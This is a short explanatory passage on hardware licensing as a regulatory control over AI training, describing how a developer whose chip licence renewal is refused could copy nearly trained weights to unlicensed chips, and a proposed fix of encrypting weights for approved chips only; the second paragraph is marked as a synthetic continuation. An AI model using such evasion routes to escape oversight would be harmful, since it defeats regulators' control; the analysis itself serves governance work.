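An expired licence stops the chips that need it from computing, but it does not delete a trained model. If the regulator in the example refuses the ninth renewal, the developer keeps a model that has already had 93% of its planned training. The developer can copy the weights to chips that work without a licence and run the model there, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Refusing an early renewal therefore restricts the developer more than refusing a late one, even though the regulator has less evidence when it makes the early decisions.

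As a partial remedy, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could encrypt a model's weights before they left the chip, so that only approved chips could decrypt and run them. A regulator could then withdraw a finished model by refusing to renew those chips' licences, provided that no unencrypted copy had leaked.
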